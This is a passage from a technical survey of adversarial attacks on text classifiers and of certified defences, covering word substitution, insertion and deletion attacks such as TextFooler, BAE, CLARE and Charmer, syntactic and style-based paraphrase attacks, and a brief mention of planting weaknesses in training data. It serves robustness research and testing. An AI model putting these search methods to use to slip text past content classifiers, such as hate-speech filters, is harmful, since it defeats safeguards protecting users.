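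Putting "So" in front therefore leaves the position term unchanged for every pair of original words. Adding a word in the middle puts the words before it one step further from the words after it. Moving the "because" clause keeps the distances within each clause but changes those between clauses. "Because" was four places after "committee" and is now six places before it. In models that generate text, each token can also draw only on earlier ones, so "committee" can draw on "cost" only after the move. Rotary embeddings remove one cause of sensitivity to a shift, but the model still has to process the new word or order.

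Substituting a rare synonym or changing a single letter can increase the number of tokens. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) gives the example of "boston", which is one token, and the misspelling "bosfon", which is three ("bo", "sf" and "on"). The change is one substitution when counted in letters or words, but three edits when counted in tokens. The paper's attack first splits the correctly spelt word into several pieces and then replaces only the middle ones, which helps to keep the number of tokens steady.

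The same visible word can also be encoded as different tokens. *Say Anything but This* (2026) found that some words had a different number of tokens in prompts to Gemma 3 4B than in its answers. One common reason was that the vocabulary contains versions of a token with and without a leading space. Such differences can affect behaviour. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) found that language models are vulnerable to unusual splits of their input, and that training on randomly varied splits makes them substantially more robust.

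### When the model is flexible but the test is not

A robustness test or proof can be limited to one input length even when the model accepts any length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues studied convolutional classifiers that process short stretches of text and add up the results, so an extra word only adds more terms to the sum. But earlier proofs for such classifiers, based on interval bounds, assumed a fixed input length and could cover only replacements.

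The word lists of Jia and colleagues have a similar restriction, because each list belongs to one position in the original text. The researchers keep a candidate only if a language model scores it as fitting the six original words on either side nearly as well as the original word does. Preparing the lists in advance stops a word from drifting in meaning through repeated replacements, but an inserted word has no position in the original and therefore no list.

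Padding the example sentence to eleven places and treating "So" as eleven replacements does not solve this, because a guarantee for any eleven replacements in eleven places would cover every possible text of that length. Only a classifier that gives the same answer to all of them could have such a guarantee. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) write in *RS-Del* that neighbourhoods of fixed length exclude sequences that are "even slightly misaligned". An objection to Text-CRS, a method that offers some guarantees for insertions, is based on a similar shift of positions.

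A guarantee for edit distance has to compare texts of different lengths directly. The proof in *RS-Del* compares two texts through their longest common subsequence, which deleting words from either text can produce.

### Why a small edit distance does not mean the same meaning

No edit-distance budget can separate the harmless changes from the harmful one, because the harmful change, adding "not", takes the fewest edits. A budget of one edit allows "not" but excludes the passive, which takes four edits, and the moved clause, which takes ten. A budget of ten allows the moved clause, but it also allows every other text of up to ten words, because ten edits are enough to rewrite the whole sentence. A classifier with a guarantee that large would have to give all those texts the same label, so it would not be useful.

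Ten edits are a smaller share of a longer text, so a guarantee that covers a moved clause is at least possible there. But in Huang and colleagues' tests for *CERT-ED*, the median certified radius on five datasets ranged from two to eight words, even though texts in the longest dataset averaged 385 words. Moving a five-word clause past five or more different words would usually exceed these limits.

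A guarantee that covers a few arbitrary edits is more reasonable for fake news detection than for film reviews. One word can decide the verdict of a film review, whereas detecting fake news, as Huang and colleagues point out, usually relies on features of the whole article. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning, so attacks that aim to produce paraphrases need a separate check on meaning.

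## Attacks that replace, insert and delete words

If the vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, more than a million texts are one edit away from the example sentence, so an attack can't try them all. It needs shortcuts for choosing where to edit and which words to try. These shortcuts often affect which paraphrases a test can reach more than the list of permitted operations does.

Most of the attacks below date from 2018 to 2021 and mainly targeted classifiers built on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. The newest, from 2024, also targeted Llama 2. The success rates are only weak evidence about current models, but the search methods are still useful to know because most need only a classifier's scores and could run on newer classifiers.

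### Replacing one word at a time

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe TextFooler, the attack with which most later ones compare themselves. The attacker can run the classifier on any text and read its score for each label, but has no other access. Each such run is a query. The attack has four steps:

1. Rank the words by importance. For each word wᵢ in a text X with the correct label Y, delete the word and measure how far the score F_Y falls: I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without wᵢ). If the deletion changes the predicted label, add the rise in the new label's score. Then remove very common words, such as "the" and "when", from the ranking.
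2. Take the most important word and list up to 50 near-synonyms, using embeddings designed for finding synonyms.
3. Discard candidates with a different part of speech, and those that make the sentence too dissimilar according to an automatic measure.
4. Try the remaining candidates. If any of them changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most, and go on to the next word.

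On short news items, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 94.2% to 12.5%. It replaced 22% of the words, or about nine per item, and used 357 queries per item on average. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with only 6.1% of the words replaced, but the longer texts took 1,134 queries each.

TextFooler deletes words only to rank them. It runs the classifier on every version of the text with one word missing, but never returns one of these versions, even if the deletion changes the label.

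*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) follows the same plan but gets its candidates from BERT, a masked language model that learned to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. To rank the words, the attack replaces each one in turn with a mask token instead of deleting it. To find candidates, it gives BERT the whole sentence with nothing hidden and takes the most probable words at each position. Leaving the word visible helps to keep the meaning, because with "cat" hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well predict "dog". It also lets a single run of BERT produce candidates for every position. On the news items, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 10.6%, replaced 15.4% of the words and used 213 queries.

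TextFooler and BERT-Attack both replace words one for one. TextFooler can replace "rejected" with "refused" but not with "turned down", because its candidates are single words. BERT-Attack also keeps the number of word pieces the same. If BERT's tokeniser splits a word into three pieces, the attack builds its substitutes from combinations of three predicted pieces.

### A table with one row per position

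*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) shows the same restriction more clearly. Attacks on images use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so Guo and colleagues search for a probability distribution over texts, since probabilities can be.

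They store it in a table Θ with n rows, one for each token of the original, and V columns, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns row i into probabilities πᵢ for the token at position i. The model then receives a weighted average of all token embeddings in place of a single embedding:

e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ e(j),

where e(j) is the embedding of token j. Because this average changes smoothly with the probabilities, the attack can follow the gradient to minimise

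(adversarial loss) + λ₁ (improbability of the text) + λ₂ (dissimilarity from the original).

The adversarial loss decreases as the model gets closer to a wrong answer, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much fluency and similarity count. Finally, the attack draws up to 100 texts from the table until the model gets one wrong. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on news items from 95.1% to 2.5%.

For a ten-token sentence and a vocabulary of 50,265, the table has ten rows and 502,650 entries. Rows can't be added or removed, so every text it can produce has ten tokens. Guo and colleagues call the restriction to replacements a clear limitation and suspect that it makes their texts less natural. The restriction comes only from the table, since their similarity measure can compare texts of different lengths.

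Limiting an attack to replacements doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. One published attack, counted as a success, changed "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water" to "There is varying assigned value". The classifier had to decide whether this sentence contradicted another one that mentioned official limits. It changed its answer from "contradiction" to "entailment", and it was probably right to drop "contradiction".

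### Inserting words

BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) can also insert words. Like TextFooler, it ranks words by how much deleting each one affects the classifier's prediction, and it starts with the most important. To insert a word, it puts a mask token to the left or right of the chosen word and takes BERT's 50 most probable words for that position. It discards those that lower an automatic similarity score too much and tries the rest on the classifier.

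BAE changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". The new sentence is clumsy but still clearly positive, yet a BERT classifier labelled it negative.

Garg and Ramakrishnan tested the attack in four modes: replacing each word it visits, inserting a word beside it, doing either, or doing both. The table gives the BERT classifier's accuracy in per cent after each attack.

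| Task | No attack | TextFooler | Replace | Insert | Either | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film review sentences | 85.28 | 30.74 | 44.05 | 32.05 | 20.34 | 19.21 |
| Opinion phrases | 90.66 | 36.23 | 43.87 | 33.49 | 24.53 | 24.34 |
| Subjective or objective | 97.0 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
| Types of question | 97.6 | 42.8 | 37.2 | 32.2 | 23.6 | 20.2 |

Insertion alone was more effective than replacement alone on all four tasks and on three smaller test sets of 100 texts each. On the film review sentences, the "either" mode fooled the classifier on 24.3% of the texts where replacement alone had failed. For 5.7% of the texts, it succeeded where both insertion alone and replacement alone had failed.

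The comparison makes insertion look somewhat better than it is. A new word can go on either side of an existing one, which gives the attack more candidates to try. Replacements must also have the same part of speech as the original word, a restriction that doesn't apply to insertions. The "both" mode has a further advantage because it makes two edits at each word it visits.

People found altered texts less convincing when words were inserted as well as replaced. Garg and Ramakrishnan asked three annotators to judge the sentiment of original and altered texts from three datasets. Depending on the dataset, the annotators' answers matched the label for 90.3% to 95.7% of the originals, 84.3% to 85.2% of the texts with replacements only, and 79.3% to 83.8% of the texts with both operations. On one dataset, they rated naturalness at 4.26 out of 5 for the originals, 3.91 for replacements only and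 3.71 for both. However, the texts with both operations scored higher than those with replacements only on an automatic measure of similarity. The annotators did not rate texts with insertions only, so the effect of insertion alone on meaning is unclear.

### Combining replacement, insertion and merging

CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, developed, can make a text longer or shorter. It considers three actions at each position:

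- **Replace** hides one word and fills the gap with another.
- **Insert** adds a gap after the word and fills it.
- **Merge** hides two neighbouring words behind a single gap and fills that with one word.

Merging deletes a word when the new word is one of the two it replaces. If CLARE hides "The committee" and fills the gap with "Committee", the result is the headline version of the example sentence.

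For each action, a masked language model proposes words for the gap. CLARE keeps those whose probability is above one threshold and whose similarity to the original text is above another. It then tries every remaining word on the classifier and chooses the one that most reduces the probability of the correct label y. The score of an action a on a text x is

s(a) = −p(y | a(x)),

so a higher score means that the classifier is less confident in the correct answer. A text of n words has up to 3n actions. CLARE keeps only the best one at each position, to avoid piling up changes in the same place, and applies them from the highest score down until the label changes or it reaches a limit. It calculates all the scores on the original text and doesn't update them after each edit, so it can miss combinations that work only together.

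Li, Zhang and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier with different combinations of the operations enabled, using 1,000 news items. The share of words changed is averaged over successful attacks only. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so lower perplexity indicates more fluent text.

| Version of the attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
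| Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 95.3 |
| Insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 93.1 |
| Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 85.6 |
| All three | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 |
| All three, without the language model's threshold | 95.7% | 6.8% | 162.8 |

In CLARE, insertion and replacement were about equally successful. Merging did worse, partly because CLARE allows it only within noun phrases. Allowing all three operations raised the success rate by 12.4 points over replacement alone and changed fewer words. Removing the language model's threshold raised it by another 16.6 points but made the text much less fluent. Success rates from different attacks are therefore hard to compare, because a looser filter can raise them more than an extra operation.

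Judges compared CLARE's and TextFooler's versions of 300 news items that both attacks had altered successfully. They found CLARE's version closer in meaning 56.1% of the time and TextFooler's 15.8%. They also preferred CLARE for fluency, by 42.5% to 8.9%. When judges labelled the topics themselves, they agreed with the official label for 68.0% of CLARE's texts and 70.1% of TextFooler's. Agreement was only 71% for the original news items, mainly because some topics overlap. There are no separate human ratings for insertion, replacement and merging.

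One published example shows how easily an insertion can change the correct answer. In a story, a woman tries out a magic word "but nothing happened", and the classifier must label how the story relates to the sentence "She became frustrated when the spell didn't work". CLARE inserted "unexpected" to make "nothing unexpected happened", and the classifier's answer changed from "neutral" to "contradiction". The altered story suggests that the spell did what she expected, so "contradiction" is a reasonable answer.

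### Why more operations cost more queries

Suppose a sentence has ten words and 50 candidate words pass the filters in every gap. TextFooler needs ten queries to rank the words and then at most 50 for each word it tries to replace. If the third replacement changes the label, the attack has used at most 160 queries. CLARE scores every combination of action, position and candidate before it makes its first edit, which takes about 3 × 10 × 50 = 1,500 queries.

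Only part of this difference comes from having more operations. With replacement alone, CLARE would still need about 500 queries, because it scores all the candidates before choosing where to edit. BAE ranks the words first, so insertion adds only about 100 queries for each word it visits, for the gaps on either side.

On long texts, a flexible attack can be weaker in practice because of the computation it requires. For *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues ran several attacks on the same undefended RoBERTa classifiers. They stopped each attack after ten minutes, limited CLARE to 10,000 queries, and counted a timeout as a failed attack. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in per cent after each attack.

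| Dataset | Average words | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE, insert only | CLARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics | 38 | 94.50 | 22.10 | 29.00 | 58.50 | 29.50 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 94.80 | 8.00 | 9.20 | 28.10 | 50.30 |
| Spam | 228 | 97.59 | 36.20 | 54.55 | 94.80 | 92.05 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.50 | 64.60 | 57.20 | 80.10 | 91.50 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95.50 | 50.70 | 51.30 | 58.60 | 84.50 |

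TextFooler, which can only replace words, beat CLARE on every dataset, by a small margin on short news items and a very large one on spam. With 50 candidates per gap, CLARE would need 34,650 queries before its first edit to a 231-word review, well over the limit. CLARE did fool the classifier on many reviews, so the real number of candidates must often be lower. The attacks also use different filters, so the number of queries may not explain the whole difference. A tester who ran only CLARE on the spam classifier would report 92% robust accuracy for a model that word replacements alone can reduce to 36%.

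Li, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ranking, but they tested texts of at most 100 tokens and did not report query counts. Huang and colleagues give query counts for CLARE on news items, but only against two defended models, where it averaged 4,253 and 8,891 queries.

An attacker who searches on a different model needs less access to the target. Guo and colleagues optimised their probability table against GPT-2, then tried samples from the table on a BERT news classifier. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 8.8%, took 107 queries on average, and required only the classifier's labels, not its scores.

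An attacker can also search once for words that change a model's predictions on many texts. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) gives the example of inserting "zoning tapping fiennes" before a review that calls a film "thoroughly delightful", which changes the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. This kind of attack dates from 2019. The drawback is that anyone reading the text would notice the nonsense at the start.

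### Deleting words while the answer stays the same

Deletion can also reveal a different kind of failure. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) uses a method called input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word from a text for as long as the model's answer stays the same. It measures importance almost as TextFooler does, by how much the model's confidence falls when a word is missing, but TextFooler starts with the most important word.

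One of their models had to answer the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" from a passage about two teams that practised in different places. The word that mattered least to the model's answer was "Broncos". Without it, the question doesn't identify the team, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. It did the same when only "Where did practice Super" was left.

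The team tested three tasks and let the search explore several deletions at each step. Questions about a passage shrank to 2.27 words on average, questions about an image to 2.30, and sentences in an entailment task to 1.50. People could no longer do the tasks reliably. Their score on the questions about a passage fell from 80.58 to 31.72, and they showed little preference between these questions and ones shortened at random.

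Input reduction reveals cases where the text no longer supports any answer but the model's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of an adversarial example. A classifier that always outputs "yes" would withstand every other attack in this section, since nothing can change its answer, but input reduction would expose it. Robustness to deletion is therefore desirable only up to a point, because a guarantee that covers the deletion of any one word would require the model to keep its answer even when that word is "Broncos".

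Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because ordinary training does not push a model to give low-confidence predictions on meaningless input. When they trained the passage model to give uncertain predictions on reduced questions, the average length of a reduced question rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

Models can be insensitive to some deletions and very sensitive to others. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) deleted random words from questions that BERT had to sort by type, and BERT's score fell from 90.4 to 75.1. Repeating a random word, which adds length but almost no content, lowered the score only to 89.3.

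### Inserting and deleting characters

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Charmer, an attack that edits single characters. To handle changes of length, Charmer first puts an empty slot between all the characters and at both ends, so "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_". Every edit is then a replacement in this longer string. Filling an empty slot inserts a character, replacing a character with an empty slot deletes it, and replacing one character with another is a substitution. Afterwards, the attack removes the remaining empty slots.

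A text of m characters has 2m + 1 slots, so an alphabet of A characters allows at most (2m + 1)(A + 1) single edits. The example sentence has 61 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, so it has 123 slots. With an alphabet of 100 characters, trying every edit would take 12,423 queries. Charmer first tests each slot by putting a space in it, keeps the 20 slots where this brings the model closest to an error, and tries every character only there. This takes 123 + 20 × 101 = 2,143 queries. Charmer then makes the best edit, ranks the slots again and repeats. Updating the ranking lets it account for interactions that CLARE can miss.

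Charmer fooled a BERT classifier on every short film review that the classifier had originally labeled correctly, using an average of 1.47 character edits. Against Llama 2-Chat 7B, a faster version that keeps only one slot succeeded on 95.47% of the reviews, compared with 85.79% for TextFooler.

Charmer also shows how much a defence can depend on its threat model. One defence against typos assumed that attackers alter each word only once, use only lower-case English letters, leave short words alone, and never change the first or last letter of a word. Under these rules, Charmer succeeded 0.96% of the time. Dropping only the lower-case rule, which allowed characters such as spaces, raised this to 98.09%.

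Most of these edits are typing errors, which are a small part of how people paraphrase. They can also change the meaning. Replacing one letter in the example sentence turns "because it cost too much" into "because it lost too much".

### Paraphrases that these attacks can't reach

Many ordinary paraphrases change function words, which some of the attacks exclude. TextFooler doesn't replace them, and BAE removes them from its candidates, using a standard list that includes "so", "not", "was" and "by". This prevents BAE from inserting "not" into the example sentence and reversing the answer, which is useful, but it also prevents BAE from inserting the harmless "So" or the "was" and "by" needed for the passive. Most of Bhagat and Hovy's operations can involve function words, so the filter excludes many paraphrases.

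CLARE's three operations can in principle turn any text into any other, but the search prevents most of these changes. Four edits would make the example sentence passive: inserting "proposal" after the first "the", replacing "committee" with "was", inserting "by" after "rejected", and replacing the second "proposal" with "committee". These edits make sense only together, but CLARE evaluates each one separately on the original sentence. Replacing "committee" with "was" gives "The was rejected the proposal", which a language model would almost certainly reject.

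Moving the because-clause to the front is even less feasible, since it takes ten edits and the intermediate sentences are gibberish. Splitting a sentence in two or changing direct speech to reported speech causes similar problems. A search could get past the intermediate steps by checking fluency only at the end, but it would then have to choose among far more texts. It is more practical to move a whole phrase or rewrite the sentence in a single step.

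## Attacks that reorder words or rewrite whole sentences

Reordering the words of a sentence can keep its meaning, change it, or leave the sentence meaningless. The model should respond differently in each case.

| Effect on meaning | Original | Reordered | What the model should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | The committee rejected the proposal because it cost too much. | Because it cost too much, the committee rejected the proposal. | Give the same answer |
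| Destroyed | The committee rejected the proposal because it cost too much. | Much the because committee cost proposal it too the rejected. | Lose confidence in its answer |
| Changed | Flights from New York to Florida | Flights from Florida to New York | Treat the two as different |

Researchers disagree about whether a model should react to shuffled words. In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) list word shuffling with typos and doubled punctuation as noise that leaves the correct label unchanged, so they count a drop in accuracy on shuffled text as a lack of robustness. Other researchers count it as a failure if the model does *not* react to shuffling. A model that ignored word order completely would look perfectly robust in the first kind of study and incompetent in the second. Which view is right depends on the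 task. A shuffled review containing "thrilling" is probably still favourable, but nobody can tell from a shuffled flight request which city is the destination.

### Shuffled words

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) trained BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on six yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each input. They used only inputs the model had classified correctly, with equal numbers for each answer, so accuracy was 100% before the change and guessing would give 50%. In a second version, they swapped two random nouns, which turned "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?"

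| Task | Accuracy with words shuffled | Accuracy with two nouns swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Does one text entail the other? | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Are two news sentences paraphrases? | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| Is the film review positive? | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |

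The models could detect shuffling when the task was to judge grammar, but mostly ignored it on other tasks. Their 83.2% accuracy on question pairs is worse than it looks. A shuffled question doesn't mean the same thing as any other question, so a model should answer "no" every time, which would score 50%. To reach 83.2%, the models must have still answered "yes" for at least 66% of the true duplicates.

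*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) tested entailment, where the model labels a pair of sentences "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The researchers made 100 shuffled versions of each pair, moving every word out of its original place. RoBERTa labelled 90.6% of the unshuffled pairs correctly, and for 98.7% of the pairs it gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version. Random guessing would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries, which makes the second figure less impressive.

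A better measure is how often RoBERTa's answer stayed the same after the words were shuffled. When RoBERTa had labelled the original pair correctly, it gave the same label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions on average, usually with high confidence. When it had labelled the original pair incorrectly, it gave the correct label to 38.3% of the shuffled versions. A model that ignored word order would score 100% and 0%, so RoBERTa used word order to some extent.

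Two experts labelled 200 sentence pairs with shuffled words and got 58.1% and 37.8% right. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 correctly, but Sinha and colleagues had selected the pairs for that reason, so comparing its score with the experts' is unfair. The experts' scores do suggest that the words alone seldom make the answer obvious to people.

This insensitivity to word order was easy to reduce. After training that rewarded uncertainty on shuffled text, RoBERTa correctly labeled at least one shuffled version for only 32.8% of the pairs, about what it would get by always choosing the same label. Its accuracy on unshuffled pairs did not fall.

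### Nearly the same words, different meaning

Models ignored word order partly because their training data had few examples in which order changed the meaning. The Quora Question Pairs corpus has about 400,000 pairs, but only about 1,000 contain exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built the PAWS dataset to fill this gap.

Their program tags each word in a sentence with its part of speech, or as a person, place or organisation. It keeps the sequence of tags as a template and refills the slots with the sentence's own words, so "New York" and "Florida" can trade places but "from" and "Florida" can't. A language model scores the results, and the program keeps the best new sentence s′ if

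LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3,

where LM is the log-likelihood and s is the original. Only about 3% of the source sentences yielded a usable swap.

Most swaps changed the meaning, so human judges rejected 88% of the resulting Wikipedia pairs as paraphrases. To balance the dataset, Zhang and colleagues also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, and the judges accepted 94.9% of those pairs. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. The full dataset has 108,463 pairs.

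The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained on the Quora corpus, with and without about 12,000 PAWS pairs made from Quora questions.

| Model | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS, trained on Quora only | PAWS, with PAWS pairs added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM, which processes words in sequence | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

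About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%. BERT scored barely higher until it was trained on PAWS pairs. The bag-of-words model, which represents a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, learned almost nothing from that training. BERT therefore failed mainly because of its original training data, while the simpler model could not represent the difference between paraphrases and non-paraphrases.

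Zhang and colleagues also measure how far the order has changed. They match the words of the two texts and compute the inversion rate, which is the share of pairs of matched words whose order is reversed. In the example sentence, moving the because-clause to the front reverses 25 of 45 pairs, a rate of 0.56. A low inversion rate, like a small number of edits, does not guarantee that the meaning is preserved. Swapping "committee" and "proposal" reverses only 5 pairs, a rate of 0.11, but it makes the proposal reject the committee.

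All these results come from models released in 2020 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The tests are still usable, although current models may have seen the public PAWS pairs during training. PAWS also includes a large set that nobody checked by hand. *ParaFusion* (2024), which presents another paraphrase dataset, describes a considerable part of PAWS as noisy but the labelled part as high-quality. To test for the opposite weakness, *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) collects paraphrases that share as few words as possible.

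### Rewriting a sentence to a chosen structure

A tester can't use shuffled text or PAWS pairs to check whether a classifier copes with a moved clause or a passive. That test needs reordered sentences that keep their meaning. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a network that takes a sentence and a target structure and writes a paraphrase with that structure.

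The training data came from more than 50 million pairs, each containing an English sentence and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart into English. A parser, a program that finds grammatical structure, analysed both sentences. The network then learned to produce the second sentence from the first sentence and the second one's structure. Translation introduces passives and moved clauses by itself, so nobody had to label them by hand.

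A full parse is awkward to write, so the user supplies only its top two levels, called a template. For "She drove home." the template is a sentence made up of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A second network expands the template into a full parse, which the first network uses to write the paraphrase. A filter then discards outputs that share too few words and phrases with the original or score below 0.7 on an automatic measure of similarity.

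Iyyer and colleagues attacked a classifier with paraphrases generated from ten templates, drawn at random from the twenty most frequent. They counted an attack as successful if at least one paraphrase changed a correct answer. One successful attack turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Attacks that edit words one at a time, such as BAE and CLARE, can't produce this kind of reordering.

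The attack succeeded on 41.8% of film review sentences and 33.8% of entailment pairs, against classifiers older than BERT. Back-translation without a target structure mostly replaced words and kept the sentence structure, and it succeeded on 20.2% and 20.4%. Human judges gave the original label to 77.1% of the network's successful film review paraphrases and 77.7% of its entailment ones, compared with 68.1% and 81.0% for back-translation.

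Only 51.6% of paraphrases matched the requested template, even though the intermediate parses almost always did. Some templates don't suit the sentence they are applied to. In one published example, the network dropped "moody, heartbreaking" from a favourable review to fit the template, and the classifier's answer changed. Those words were part of the praise, so it is doubtful that the change should count as the classifier's error.

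### Turning single failures into rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, also started with back-translation, but used it to find rewrite rules that cause errors in many inputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Translate each sentence x into Portuguese and French and back to get paraphrases x′, and keep those that change a correct answer. The score for closeness in meaning is S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)), where P is the probability that back-translation assigns. The division makes scores comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases splits the probability among them.
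2. Turn each change into candidate rules. "What color is it?" → "Which color is it?" suggests "What → Which", "What color → Which color" and "What [noun] → Which [noun]".
3. Discard rules that often produce a bad paraphrase. "What → Which" fails because it also produces "Which is he doing?"
4. Choose a small set R of rules that causes many different errors, by maximising Σₓ max_{r ∈ R} S(x, r(x)) · E(x, r(x)), where r(x) is the rewritten sentence and E is 1 if it passes the meaning threshold and changes the answer, and 0 otherwise.

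Finding the best set of rules exactly is too slow, so the method repeatedly adds the rule that increases the total most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

Many of the rules make tiny changes. On a model that answered questions about a passage, replacing "?" with "??" made 3% of correct answers wrong, and starting a question with "So" made 2% wrong. On a model that answered questions about images, changing "color" to "colour" made 2.2% wrong. The first two rules add tokens, so a test limited to word replacement would miss them.

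Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in the field to write their own rewording rules and then vet 20 automatically generated ones per task. On average, they accepted 8.69 of the 20 for questions about images and 17.32 for film reviews. In a comparison of at most ten rules of each kind per person, the accepted automatic rules changed 14.2% of correct answers about images and 10.9% of those about reviews, while their own rules changed only 3.0% and 3.3%.

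The high acceptance rate for reviews partly reflects a loose standard. One accepted rule replaced "is" with "was", which keeps the sentiment but changes the tense, and Vila Rigat would not call the result a paraphrase. The rules also stay close to the original wording. Automatic rewrites that fooled the models differed from the original by an average of 6.2 characters for image questions and 9.0 for reviews, while those that online workers wrote by hand differed by 18.1 and 43.3.

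### Changing the style

An attacker can also specify a style instead of a structure. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, rewrote inputs in the style of Shakespeare, tweets, Bible verses, romantic poetry and song lyrics. They used STRAP, a system from *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020). STRAP paraphrases a sentence into neutral wording, then applies a second model trained to turn neutral wording into the chosen style.

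The attack tries the styles one by one, and repeats with new random choices until the classifier makes a mistake or the attack reaches 50 queries. If several rewrites work, it returns the one most similar to the original. The table compares the attack's success rate with that of Iyyer and colleagues' network under the same query limit. Rates are in per cent, with the range across three classifiers (BERT and two smaller related models).

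| Task | Style transfer | Network with target structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film review sentences | 91.5–96.2 | 52.8–64.7 |
| News topics | 58.4–89.5 | 30.9–51.0 |
| Hate speech | 31.0–59.0 | 1.4–7.6 |

Qi and colleagues suggest that hate speech was harder to attack because it contains abusive words that largely determine the classifier's decision and that a paraphraser can't easily replace. If they are right, this is a limitation of paraphrase attacks in general.

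The success rates include many rewrites that did not keep the original meaning. Human judges found the original sentiment in only 49.5% of the successful style-transfer rewrites of film reviews, and in 43% for the other network. Counting only valid rewrites lowers the success rate against BERT from about 91% to about 45%. Only 3% of rewrites were valid for an attack that altered a numerical representation of the sentence and turned it back into text.

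### Training a language model to attack

None of these paraphrasers learns from the classifier's mistakes. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained one that does. They started with FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, and trained it on 76,857 paraphrase pairs, having removed pairs that shared too many words or kept them in much the same order. Then they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The reward for rewriting x as x̂ was

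r = 0.5 · (1 − p(y | x̂)) + 0.5 · MI(x, x̂),

where p(y | x̂) is the classifier's probability for the correct label y. MI, or mutual implication, is the average of two scores from an entailment model: how strongly x entails x̂, and how strongly x̂ entails x. A penalty kept the paraphraser from drifting too far from its starting point.

Five classifiers scored between 63.4% and 89.8% on the paraphraser's rewrites before it was trained with reinforcement learning, and between 34.7% and 41.5% on its rewrites afterward.

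Because the reward is a sum, the attacker can make up for lost meaning by fooling the classifier. A rewrite that completely fools the classifier but has an MI of 0 gets a reward of 0.5, the same as a perfect paraphrase that the classifier labels correctly with certainty. Kassem and Saad later discard rewrites with an MI below 0.5, but a text that follows from the original without implying it can score exactly 0.5 and pass. One of their published examples changes a review that says a film "proves that a fresh take is always possible" to one that says it "proves that you dont need to reinvent the wheel". Both reviews are favourable, but they make nearly opposite points.

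Current language models can probably write much better paraphrases than FLAN-T5, but *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) warns that flawless sentences may stand out in some domains. A grammatical rewrite of a careless tweet could keep the meaning and still look suspicious. The paper used large language models to plant hidden weaknesses in a classifier's training data, not to attack a finished classifier.

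### Why the validity figures disagree

Human raters have checked several of these attacks on film review sentences. The table gives the share of successful rewrites that they judged to have kept the original sentiment.

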